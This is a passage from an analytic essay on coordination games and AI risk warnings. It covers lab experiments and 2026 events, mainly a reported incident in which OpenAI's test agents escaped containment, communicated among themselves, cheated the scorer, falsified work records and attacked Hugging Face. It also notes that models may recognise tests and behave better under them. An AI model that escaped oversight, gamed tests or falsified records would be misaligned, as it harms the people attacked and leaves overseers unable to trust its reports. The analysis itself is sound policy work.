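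Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

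This doubt affects reassuring results more than alarming ones. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and an assessment wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of safe systems. If the assessment catches 95% of dangerous systems, a reassuring result lowers the probability of danger to about 1%. If it catches only 40%, because dangerous systems often look safe when tested, a reassuring result lowers the probability only to about 14%. An alarm would raise the probability to 83% with the first assessment and still raise it to 67% with the second. Rivals who suspect that an AI can hide danger should therefore give less weight to a reassuring result, but they have much less reason to dismiss an alarm.

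### Whether this applies to today's systems

A sceptic can reply that none of these findings shows an AI trying to stop governments from acting together. Cheating on a task or behaving better in a test falls far short of choosing what Washington and Beijing each believe. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents operating inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and did not cover relations between states.

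The reply is persuasive for current systems. A successful deceiver would leave no evidence, but neither would a harmless system, so a lack of evidence can't justify a high probability of deception. METR's explanation of why the risk was low is a stronger reason for caution. If the systems were safe mostly because their abilities were limited, the conclusion may not hold for more capable models. For now, analysts have better reason to treat distorted tests as a source of error that testers can study than to assume that an AI is choosing each rival's evidence.

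## Checking the predictions against experiments

Economists and psychologists have tested many of these predictions by having people, usually students, play the games for small sums of money. None of the experiments with people concerned AI, but they show where real behaviour differs from the theory.

### Whether people use cutoffs

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared groups whose members all saw the same information with groups whose members each had a private signal. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), gives the details. In total, 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona played in groups of 15 and earned between €14 and €22 each on average, depending on the session.

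In each situation, students chose whether to continue or act. Continuing paid a fixed amount T, either 20 or 50 points. Acting paid Y, a random number between 10 and 90, if enough of the group acted, and nothing otherwise. Fewer students had to act when Y was higher. In most sessions, ten were needed when Y was 40 and five when it was 60. Students saw Y itself in the public sessions, while in the private sessions each saw a signal of Y that could be wrong by up to 10. Every group faced 160 situations over 16 rounds and saw the results after each round.

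Most students did use cutoffs. In about 92% of cases, a student's ten choices in a round fitted a single sensible cutoff. The table compares the average cutoffs in these sessions with two benchmarks.

| | T = 20 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest Y at which joint action pays | 20 | 50 |
| Cutoff the theory predicts with private signals | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Actual cutoff with private signals | 42.0 | 57.0 |
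| Actual cutoff with public information | 37.8 | 52.6 |

With private signals, the theory was almost exactly right when T was 20 and much too pessimistic when T was 50. In the public sessions with T at 50, students risked 50 points to gain about 3. The cutoffs still moved in the directions the theory predicts, rising when continuing earned more points and falling when success needed fewer people.

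Cutoffs varied about as much from group to group with public information as with private signals. Public information therefore did not make the groups unpredictable, although the theory allows many outcomes when everyone knows Y. Members of the same group coordinated better when information was public. In 24 of 26 public stages, a single value of Y separated every success from every failure, compared with 9 of 24 private stages. Public information also cut about 2.5 points from the level of Y needed for joint action to succeed, which made success about 3 percentage points more likely overall.

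Heinemann and colleagues found that students in the public sessions behaved as if each expected every other student to act with a probability of about two thirds, rather than one half. They arrived at this figure after seeing the data, so it needs testing in other experiments. If Alder and Birch were equally optimistic about each other, their cutoff would be 3.3 instead of 5, and they would act together at stakes of 4.

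The optimism had limits, since no group settled on a joint action that needed more than 12 of its 15 members. The working paper also cites experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which groups of 14 to 16 never reached the better outcome when it needed every member, though pairs did. These results are discouraging for a halt that every AI company must join, but less so if only two or three companies matter.

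### When the evidence becomes more precise

In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino varied how accurate the private signals were. The 202 students, from New York University, played 50 rounds with the same partner and earned about $30 on average. Acting cost 18 points, and a student who acted received a prize if the partner also acted or if the prize was above 100. The prize varied widely around an average of 50.

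Joint action is worthwhile whenever the prize is above 18, but a student who thinks the partner equally likely to act or continue should expect to gain from acting only when it is above 36. The theory predicts a cutoff close to 36 when signals are precise. It predicts a lower cutoff when signals are noisy, because students should then rely more on the average prize of 50, which is well above the cost. The students' choices were nearly the opposite of these predictions.

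| Standard deviation of the signal's error | Predicted cutoff | Actual cutoff | Actual cutoff in sessions that also asked about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 0 | several possible | 22.1 | not tested |

To find out why, Szkup and Trevino ran new sessions with 58 of the students, who also estimated the prize and the chance that their partner would act. The students estimated the prize well, especially when signals were fairly precise, but they misjudged their partner. They thought the partner was more likely to act than the theory implies when signals were precise, and less likely when signals were very noisy. Szkup and Trevino call these errors "sentiments". Students seem to have treated doubt about the prize as a reason to doubt that their partner would act.

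These beliefs were largely self-fulfilling because both partners held them. With precise signals, students in the original sessions earned an average of 34.5 points, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned in equilibrium. With the noisiest signals, they earned slightly less than they would have in equilibrium. Szkup and Trevino's explanation fit the results better than several other theories of imperfect reasoning, but they designed it after seeing the first set of results.

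Better private tests might therefore lower the cutoff for Alder and Birch, whereas in the basic model the size of the errors does not affect it. But the students had no reason to think their partners were biased. If rivals suspect each other of complacency, more precise tests could still raise the cutoff.

Precise knowledge doesn't always make people optimistic either. *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) cites an experiment by Kim and Palfrey in which people who knew the payoffs coordinated on the risky outcome only 12% of the time.

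### How people use public information

According to Yang, people who have both public and private evidence respond more strongly to the public evidence. Morris and Shin predicted the direction of this effect, but its size depends on how many levels of beliefs about beliefs people reason through. Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments in which people did not get beyond about three.

In Morris and Shin's model, people want to match both the truth and each other. When the two signals are equally precise and r is 0.75, people give the public signal 80% of the weight in equilibrium. A person who assumes that everyone else simply estimates the truth would give it 69%, and one who reasons a step further would give it 76%. Limited reasoning therefore reduces the influence of a public warning, but most of the effect remains.

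People may also process a public number imprecisely. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (Frydman and Nunnari, 2021), participants played 300 rounds of an investment game with changing partners. The payoff from not investing changed each round, and both players could see it. Their choices were more erratic when this payoff varied more widely between rounds, which suggests they had trouble working out what each choice was worth. They made similar errors against a computer whose strategy they knew. Frydman and Nunnari estimate that about half of the randomness in behaviour came from this trouble valuing the choices.

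If they are right, each player in effect has a private signal even when the evidence is public. That could explain why Heinemann's groups settled on predictable cutoffs even though theory allowed many. It would also make two stable outcomes less likely after a very precise public warning.

An announcement may influence people even if it contains no information about the payoffs. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) gave players random signals unrelated to what they could earn. When the signals were public and conspicuous, players often coordinated on them. Strongly correlated private signals could have a similar effect, even where following them was not an equilibrium. Two laboratories that read the same commentators might therefore move together in either direction without any official warning.

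### Rivals with unequal costs

The theory predicts less well when players differ. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, compared two ways to predict the choices of unequal players. One used the outcome that global-game theory selects. The other assumed that each player treats every possible level of participation by the others as equally likely. This simpler rule predicted individual choices better.

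This matters for the example in which Alder loses 10 by acting alone and Birch loses 30. In the theory, both act when the stakes are above about 7.5, because each takes the other's position into account. Under the simpler rule, Alder acts when the stakes are above 5, but Birch acts only when they are above 15. If the stakes are between 5 and 15, Alder acts alone and loses 10.

The advice to protect Alder rather than Birch also changes. Under the simpler rule, joint action begins when Birch is ready, so only reducing Birch's cost helps. Someone designing such protection should ask whether Birch takes Alder's greater willingness into account.

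### Private, shared and common knowledge

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested whether people act differently when a fact is common knowledge. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers and bakers, who could earn a small certain profit alone or try for a larger one together by making hot dogs and buns. They earned the larger profit only if both partners chose to work together.

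Some participants learned privately that conditions were good. Others also learned that their partner knew, or that their partner knew that they knew. The last group heard the news over a loudspeaker. In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said, in rounded figures, that about 15% tried to work together with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives about 10% for private knowledge.

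If Alder faced a rival that behaved like these participants, with stakes of 4 and a loss of 6 from acting alone, acting would be worth −4.5 to Alder after private news, −1 after shared news and 2.5 after a public announcement. If each side decides independently, one side would act alone about 50% of the time after shared news, compared with about 26% after private news or a public announcement.

The researchers told participants exactly who knew what, an advantage that real rivals may lack. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020), 802 people had to work this out for themselves. The best outcome in their two-player game was safe only if a certain fact was common knowledge, which it could never be. Even with only a few levels of shared knowledge, people played as though they had common knowledge, and said they were about as certain of their choices as if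 they did. They often incurred heavy penalties when they failed to coordinate.

People make similar mistakes when judging what others know. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) asked participants about characters in short stories. When two characters had openly witnessed an event together, 63% of participants correctly said that the characters' beliefs about each other's beliefs were justified at any depth. But 23% wrongly said the same when one character had learned of the event without the other knowing.

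In the theory of the electronic mail game, two laboratories that exchange confidential messages never act at stakes of 4. These results suggest that, in practice, one of them may wrongly conclude after a message or two that the matter is settled, and act alone.

### Paying to avoid a catastrophe

Other experiments test whether people will make sacrifices together to avoid a shared disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, the first ten costing €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, a catastrophe cost each member about €15. Before contributing, students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

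The experiment had four treatments, with ten groups in each. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. The damage was either exactly €15 or equally likely to be anywhere from €10 to €20.

Uncertainty about the damage did not make groups less successful at avoiding the catastrophe. Eight of ten groups avoided it when they knew both the damage and the threshold that would trigger it, and all ten did when only the damage was uncertain. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe, whether or not they knew the damage.

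The payoffs explain the difference. In the next table, the other nine students count as a single rival, and payoffs are in euros relative to the outcome in which nobody contributes. The damage is €15 in both columns.

| | Threshold known, each gives 15 chips | Threshold uncertain, each gives 20 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes, θ | 16.5 | 14 |
| Temptation, t | 6.75 | 21 |
| Loss if the others do not join, k | 21.75 | 24 |
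| Type of game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Average total contribution | 151 chips | 77 chips |

When the threshold is known, a student who gives nothing causes the catastrophe. When it is uncertain, the same student only raises the probability of catastrophe from 0 to 20% and saves €11, which benefits the student at the group's expense. The last chip needed to make the group completely safe costs its buyer €1 and returns only €0.20 to that buyer, although it is worth €2 to the group.

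Students also kept their pledges more often when they knew the threshold. With that knowledge, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, while 82% of those who knew only the damage gave less than they had pledged.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction that cooperation fails once uncertainty about the threshold passes a sharp dividing line, and their results strongly supported it. With the payoffs above, the line would fall where the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide. When the range is narrower, each extra chip reduces the danger enough to repay the person who buys it. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that uncertainty was especially harmful when players did not know how likely each threshold was. Groups did better when members showed early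 that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

Researchers have more recently tested warnings directly. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* describes an earlier experiment of theirs in which groups received a surprise warning halfway through the game. A warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds by 70% had no effect, but one that narrowed it by 90% more than doubled the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

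In the new experiment, 750 people played in groups of five, and each could contribute up to 40 tokens over ten rounds. Uncertainty about the threshold significantly reduced contributions when the average threshold was 150 tokens, but not when it was 100, half of what the group had. Uncertainty therefore seems to do more harm when safety requires a larger sacrifice.

Some groups began with an expected threshold of 100 and then received a warning that it was about 150. They gave more than groups that received no warning, but not significantly more than groups that faced an uncertain threshold averaging 150 from the start. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that such warnings may help people reach the old target but leave them short of the new one.

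### Which kind of uncertainty AI presents

For AI, uncertainty about damage would mean not knowing how bad it would be to lose control of a system. Uncertainty about the threshold would mean not knowing how far developers can go before they lose control, or how much restraint would prevent it. Nobody can yet name the level of capability at which control would fail. This suggests that AI resembles the experiments that had an uncertain threshold and ended badly. A company could tell itself that one more training run probably will not cross the line, just as a student could hope that holding back one chip would not matter.

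That classification is open to dispute because some measures have an obvious threshold. If three companies hold copies of an escaped model, all three must delete them, and each knows that its refusal would make the effort fail. AI danger may also have no threshold. In Gan's model of racing laboratories, the hazard grows with the pace of research, and each laboratory still goes too fast. Many of the researchers in Field's survey who see AI as a controllable tool would presumably deny there is a point of no return.

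Governments could set a threshold themselves, for example by limiting the size of training runs. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted a scientific threshold because a political one would not have been credible. Going slightly over a negotiated limit does not by itself cause a disaster, so a government would need another reason to respect it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. That made joining worthwhile for each country as long as the others joined.

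The reassuring result about damage also has a narrow scope. Even the smallest possible damage, €10, was more than a student's fair contribution of €6. The students never had to consider that there might be no danger, which is what many sceptics believe about AI. They also all had the same information, so the experiment does not show what happens when rivals hold different evidence about the damage.

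### Algorithms as players

AI systems might one day advise on such decisions or make them. Yang studied how a simple kind of AI, Q-learning, plays a currency-attack game. The program starts with no knowledge of the game and learns from the rewards its choices bring. Yang ran 1,000 simulated sessions for each version of the game.

The programs used cutoffs, but different ones from people. Their cutoffs rose as private signals became more accurate, as the theory predicts but unlike those of Szkup and Trevino's students. When information was poor, the programs took the risky action more readily than people do. Public information tended to raise their cutoffs and make them less predictable, but it lowered the cutoffs of Heinemann's students. The programs also sometimes coordinated on irrelevant noise. Language models learn from human writing rather than from repeated play of one game, so they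 may behave differently from both the programs and people.

### From students to governments and companies

The direction of the effects is the finding most likely to hold outside the laboratory. Students became more willing to act when success needed fewer people, when continuing paid less and when good news was public. Szkup and Trevino say that their results concern the direction of such effects and cannot be used to predict how often people coordinate outside the laboratory, which may depend on the number of players, their culture and their experience.

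Heinemann's students faced 160 situations and learned from their mistakes. A decision to shut down a dangerous AI may come only once, so the students' first round is a better comparison than their last. In that round, about 11 of 15 students followed a sensible cutoff, compared with at least 13 by the end. Previous success also made groups bolder. Groups that had first played with T at 50, where they coordinated successfully with fewer people, later used cutoffs about 5 points lower when T was 20. Companies that have already carried out a small joint measure might likewise find a larger one easier.

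The laboratory results are probably too optimistic because the payoffs differed from those AI companies face. In the experiments by Heinemann and colleagues and by Szkup and Trevino, continuing paid the same whatever the others did, so participants gained nothing extra by continuing while others stopped. An AI company could win customers while its rival paused. The sums were also small, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money, a guarantee that a company stopping alone does not have.

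Students also knew the rules exactly, including how large the errors in their signals could be and that everyone else's signals were equally accurate. Alder and Birch would have to judge the quality of their own tests and guess at each other's. If doubting the evidence makes each laboratory doubt its partner, as happened with Szkup and Trevino's students, the two could need much stronger evidence than the basic model suggests.

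## Applying the analysis to the AI warnings of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few months Anthropic slowed some of its own work, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. But at the end of November Anthropic's chief executive was still asking for common limits on the speed of AI development. We can match much of this sequence to parts of the model, although nobody has measured the payoffs.

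### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran many copies as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the agents tried to cheat on the test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which they thought might hold useful material.

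Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried it out. TechCentral.ie reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

OpenAI gave few details at first. Several experts told Booth that this made it hard to judge how serious the incident was. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for a fuller account. OpenAI published one on 26 August. On the same day, the evaluation group METR published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

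Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

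METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that, apart from the cases it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced how it drafted the report, but it stood by its conclusions.

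The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack. A rival reading the report would therefore learn much more about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI had solved the problem.

### What the rivals knew

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each had to decide how fast to develop AI, while the American and Chinese governments had to decide whether to restrain development in their own countries. The companies' payoffs depended partly on what the governments did, because a slowdown by American companies alone could help Chinese ones catch up. Even if all the American companies trusted each other, k could remain large.

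Before July, several companies had private evidence of similar problems. Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the attack (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. In the weeks after the attack became public, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

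This is close to the story in which Alder and Birch each discover alarming behaviour without knowing about the other's discovery. OpenAI's disclosure may have made it easier for Anthropic and Meta to disclose their own incidents, since admitting an incident is less embarrassing once a competitor has admitted a worse one. But Anthropic and Meta may instead have found their incidents only by searching their records after hearing the news.

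A company's silence is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Booth reported that laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose this one. Suppose Birch puts the chance that Alder has had a similar incident at 50%, and the chance that a company would disclose such an incident at 30%. If Alder says nothing, Birch should lower its estimate only to 41%.

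Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some facts remained private even after the August reports. Outsiders also could not tell how close each company was to its next advance, which in Ding's model determines whether a warning makes rivals speed up.

The incident also produced a small example of AI distorting evidence. METR found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained some small-scale falsification. The agents were trying to get a better score, on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would read these records. Nothing in METR's main findings suggests that they were trying to influence other companies or governments. But investigators relied on the same records to judge the danger, so an AI that is only trying to pass a test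 can also mislead people it isn't trying to deceive.

### A warning shot or a badly sealed test

Many observers called the incident a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one. Amodei made a more specific forecast in September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That window ends between March and September 2027, so his forecast can be checked.

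Others saw a failure of ordinary security. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor for OpenAI, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. Other critics, including Gary Marcus, Anil Seth and Eoin Higgins, blamed poor containment or exaggerated storytelling.

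Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked a company. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. A critic can reply that OpenAI also made the tasks impossible by mistake, and that a better test would have given the agents less reason to cheat. Both accounts could be right, because a badly designed test can still reveal a real flaw in a model.

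The two accounts call for different responses. If containment was the whole problem, each company can improve its own tests and will benefit whatever its competitors do. OpenAI did this in July when it announced strict controls on its testing, some of which would slow its research. If developers are making models more capable faster than they are learning to control them, better security at OpenAI does not remove the danger from other companies. Amodei takes this second view and asked every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it. People who think the story was exaggerated see low stakes and little reason for joint action.

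Rivals could therefore accept every fact in METR's report and still disagree about whether they faced a coordination problem. Further detail about the same incident might not settle that disagreement. A second incident at a company with much stronger containment would be more informative, because it would be harder to blame on a poorly contained test.

### Calls to slow down

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He argued for slowing down both because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up AI development. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though he wanted a slower pace rather than a halt.

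Other leaders responded within weeks. Sam Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that he had also scaled back OpenAI's development. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council. The next day, Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, joined Altman and other executives at a White House dinner for Xi Jinping.

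American officials had announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi met. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But hours later, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They have nearly the same wording, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, instead of "AI".

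The governments had agreed to talk but not to slow down, and they planned another exchange for November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly when its models are involved in a serious incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these alerts or what would happen after one.

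On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. If the companies understood the accord the same way, each learned that the others would accept audits but would probably keep racing.

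Amodei went further on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside each company, a limit on using AI to speed up AI research, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic would also delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

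### Which commitments depended on others

Most of the steps that companies had begun by early December were ones they could take alone. The table lists the main commitments.

| Commitment | Needs others to join? | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stricter controls on testing | No | Announced in July |
| Evaluators working inside Anthropic | No | Work has begun |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | No | Announced for November to January |
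| Anthropic's wait before using a new model to improve the next | No | 14 days |
| Audits and board oversight under the White House accord | Partly | Six companies have signed; voluntary |
| US–China incident channel | Yes | Agreed; staffing and procedures not public in mid-November |
| Common limits on the pace of development | Yes | Amodei still proposing them |

The accord was easier to agree on than a slowdown would be. If a measure needs all six companies, the threshold model implies that joining is worthwhile only if a company gives up less than a sixth of what success is worth. Audits could plausibly meet that condition, while a long slowdown might not. The companies' willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence of whether they would slow down together.

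Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough idea of how much its restraint depends on others. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own but wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. A company would prefer such a law in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because it binds competitors too. To tell which game Anthropic is in, we would need to know whether it would keep to a 60-day wait that its competitors had adopted voluntarily, when it could gain by breaking the common rule.

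Unilateral steps can still reassure a rival, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose Birch's private signal is 4, private errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff for a joint slowdown is 5. Alder delays a training run, and Birch infers only that Alder's signal is above 3. Birch's confidence that Alder would join a larger slowdown rises from 24% to 32%, and its estimate of the stakes rises to about 4.3. Birch would need 57% confidence to slow down at those stakes, so it continues. It would learn more from a delay that set Alder back further.

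Amodei's second essay also contains a promise that could matter more than the delay. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This suggests that some evidence would make Anthropic act alone, as the elimination argument requires. In the two-player game, one such laboratory can be enough, because the other can then expect it to act when the evidence is very strong. However, Anthropic gives up nothing until it has to keep the promise, and earlier in the year it had argued that a developer that paused alone would let less careful ones set the pace.

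A company may also benefit from acting alone. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company gains by being more responsible than its competitors. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. If he is right, k is smaller than it looks for some measures. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss.

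In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leading company has more influence on how others behave. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could set a good example from second place, which Amodei concedes would work to some extent. They disagree about whether competitors respond more to Anthropic's safety practices or to its lead. Either is possible in the model, because the safety practices can make competitors more willing to act, while the lead increases what they fear losing.

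### Why joint action remained limited

Rivals may have failed to cooperate further for at least three reasons. The evidence may have been too weak, each side may have doubted that the other was concerned, or the gains from racing may have been too tempting. The next table shows how each could produce the same outcome in a game between Alder and Birch. In all three cases, k is 10 and private errors are very small. In the doubt case, each laboratory thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other is more alarmed than it is. In the temptation case, t is 4.

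| Explanation | Estimated stakes | Cutoff | If new evidence raises the stakes by 2 | If each learns that the other is as alarmed | If inspections remove the temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 4 | 5 | Both act | Both continue | Both continue |
| Doubt about the other | 6 | 7 | Both act | Both act | Both continue |
| Temptation | 6 | 7 | Both act | Both continue | Both act |

Joint action after a worse incident would therefore not show which explanation was right, because stronger evidence of danger leads to joint action in every row. Joint action would be more informative if it followed a change that left the evidence about AI the same. If rivals acted after learning of each other's concern, doubt about that concern was probably the obstacle. The temptation to race is a better explanation if they acted only once inspectors could catch cheating.

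The events of 2026 partly support each view. The attack did little economic damage, which fits the view that the evidence was weak. The strongest calls to slow down also came after the detailed reports in August. But Amodei cited the growing speed of AI research as a separate reason, so the timing does not show that the reports changed anyone's mind. If weak evidence was the main obstacle, companies that had similar incidents should have been more willing to slow down than others. Anthropic and OpenAI fit that pattern, but their leaders had been warning about AI for years.

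Doubt about the other side's concern is a poor explanation for relations between Anthropic and OpenAI after September, because both chief executives had by then publicly endorsed more caution. Each could still doubt that the other would keep its word. Doubt about concern is a more plausible explanation for relations between governments. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi had said that it must develop under human control. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington was not worried, and might be right. If so, the obstacle would be that the two governments actually disagree about the danger, and a channel for exchanging views would help only if it changed one government's view.

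Public statements are also direct evidence of temptation, but leaders in a stag hunt would say much the same things if they expected the other side to race. Trump has talked about winning at AI, and even Amodei, who wanted to slow down, warned that Chinese companies could pull ahead. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much for global competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult. To show that temptation is the obstacle, we would need evidence that a government would keep racing even if it were sure the other had stopped.

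The model also leaves out the legal limits on coordination between companies, which may be another obstacle. If the US government allowed companies to agree on a slower pace and they soon did, those limits would have been the main reason they hadn't agreed earlier, rather than any of the three explanations.

Because k, t and q are unknown, we could choose values that fit almost any outcome, so the model's fit with these events is not evidence that it is right. Predictions made in advance would be a better test. Anthropic's delay, which is due to last until January, allows one such test. If its competitors bring forward their own training or use the time to win its customers, that would suggest the temptation is large. If they slow down as well, their choices are probably complements. Outsiders cannot easily see when a company starts a training run, so we may not learn which happened unless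 other companies also admit evaluators.

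## Designing a warning that rivals can act on together

Whoever issues a warning can choose what it says, when it comes, who announces it and what happens next. Economists call this information design, in which a designer decides in advance what players will learn in order to influence what they do. Most of their work on it concerns banks and currencies, where the designer wants to prevent a run. Someone worried about AI has the opposite aim, because they want rivals to act even though acting requires a sacrifice.

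If everyone chooses once and at the same time, the reversal only changes the labels. A depositor who leaves money in the bank corresponds to a laboratory that acts, and a sound bank corresponds to a serious danger. The reversal matters more when players can wait.

### A full report or a simple alarm

In *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games*, Goldstein and Huang (2016) study a policymaker who promises in advance to abandon a regime if its strength is below a certain threshold. If the policymaker then keeps defending the regime, people infer that it is fairly strong, and fewer attack it. An AI institute could similarly propose a joint slowdown and promise to withdraw the proposal unless the institute's tests put the stakes above a threshold. If the institute then kept the proposal in place, that would be evidence of danger.

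The game between Alder and Birch shows why such a coarse message can work better than an exact one. Suppose k is 10, there is no temptation, the errors in private signals have a standard deviation of 1, and the true stakes are 4. The institute knows the stakes, and the laboratories know its rule for announcing them.

| Announcement | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Each laboratory acts with a probability of 16% |
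| "The stakes are exactly 4" | Both acting and both continuing are equilibria |
| "The stakes are above 0" | In the worst equilibrium, each still acts with a probability of only 16% |
| "The stakes are above 3.1" | Both act, and there is no other equilibrium |

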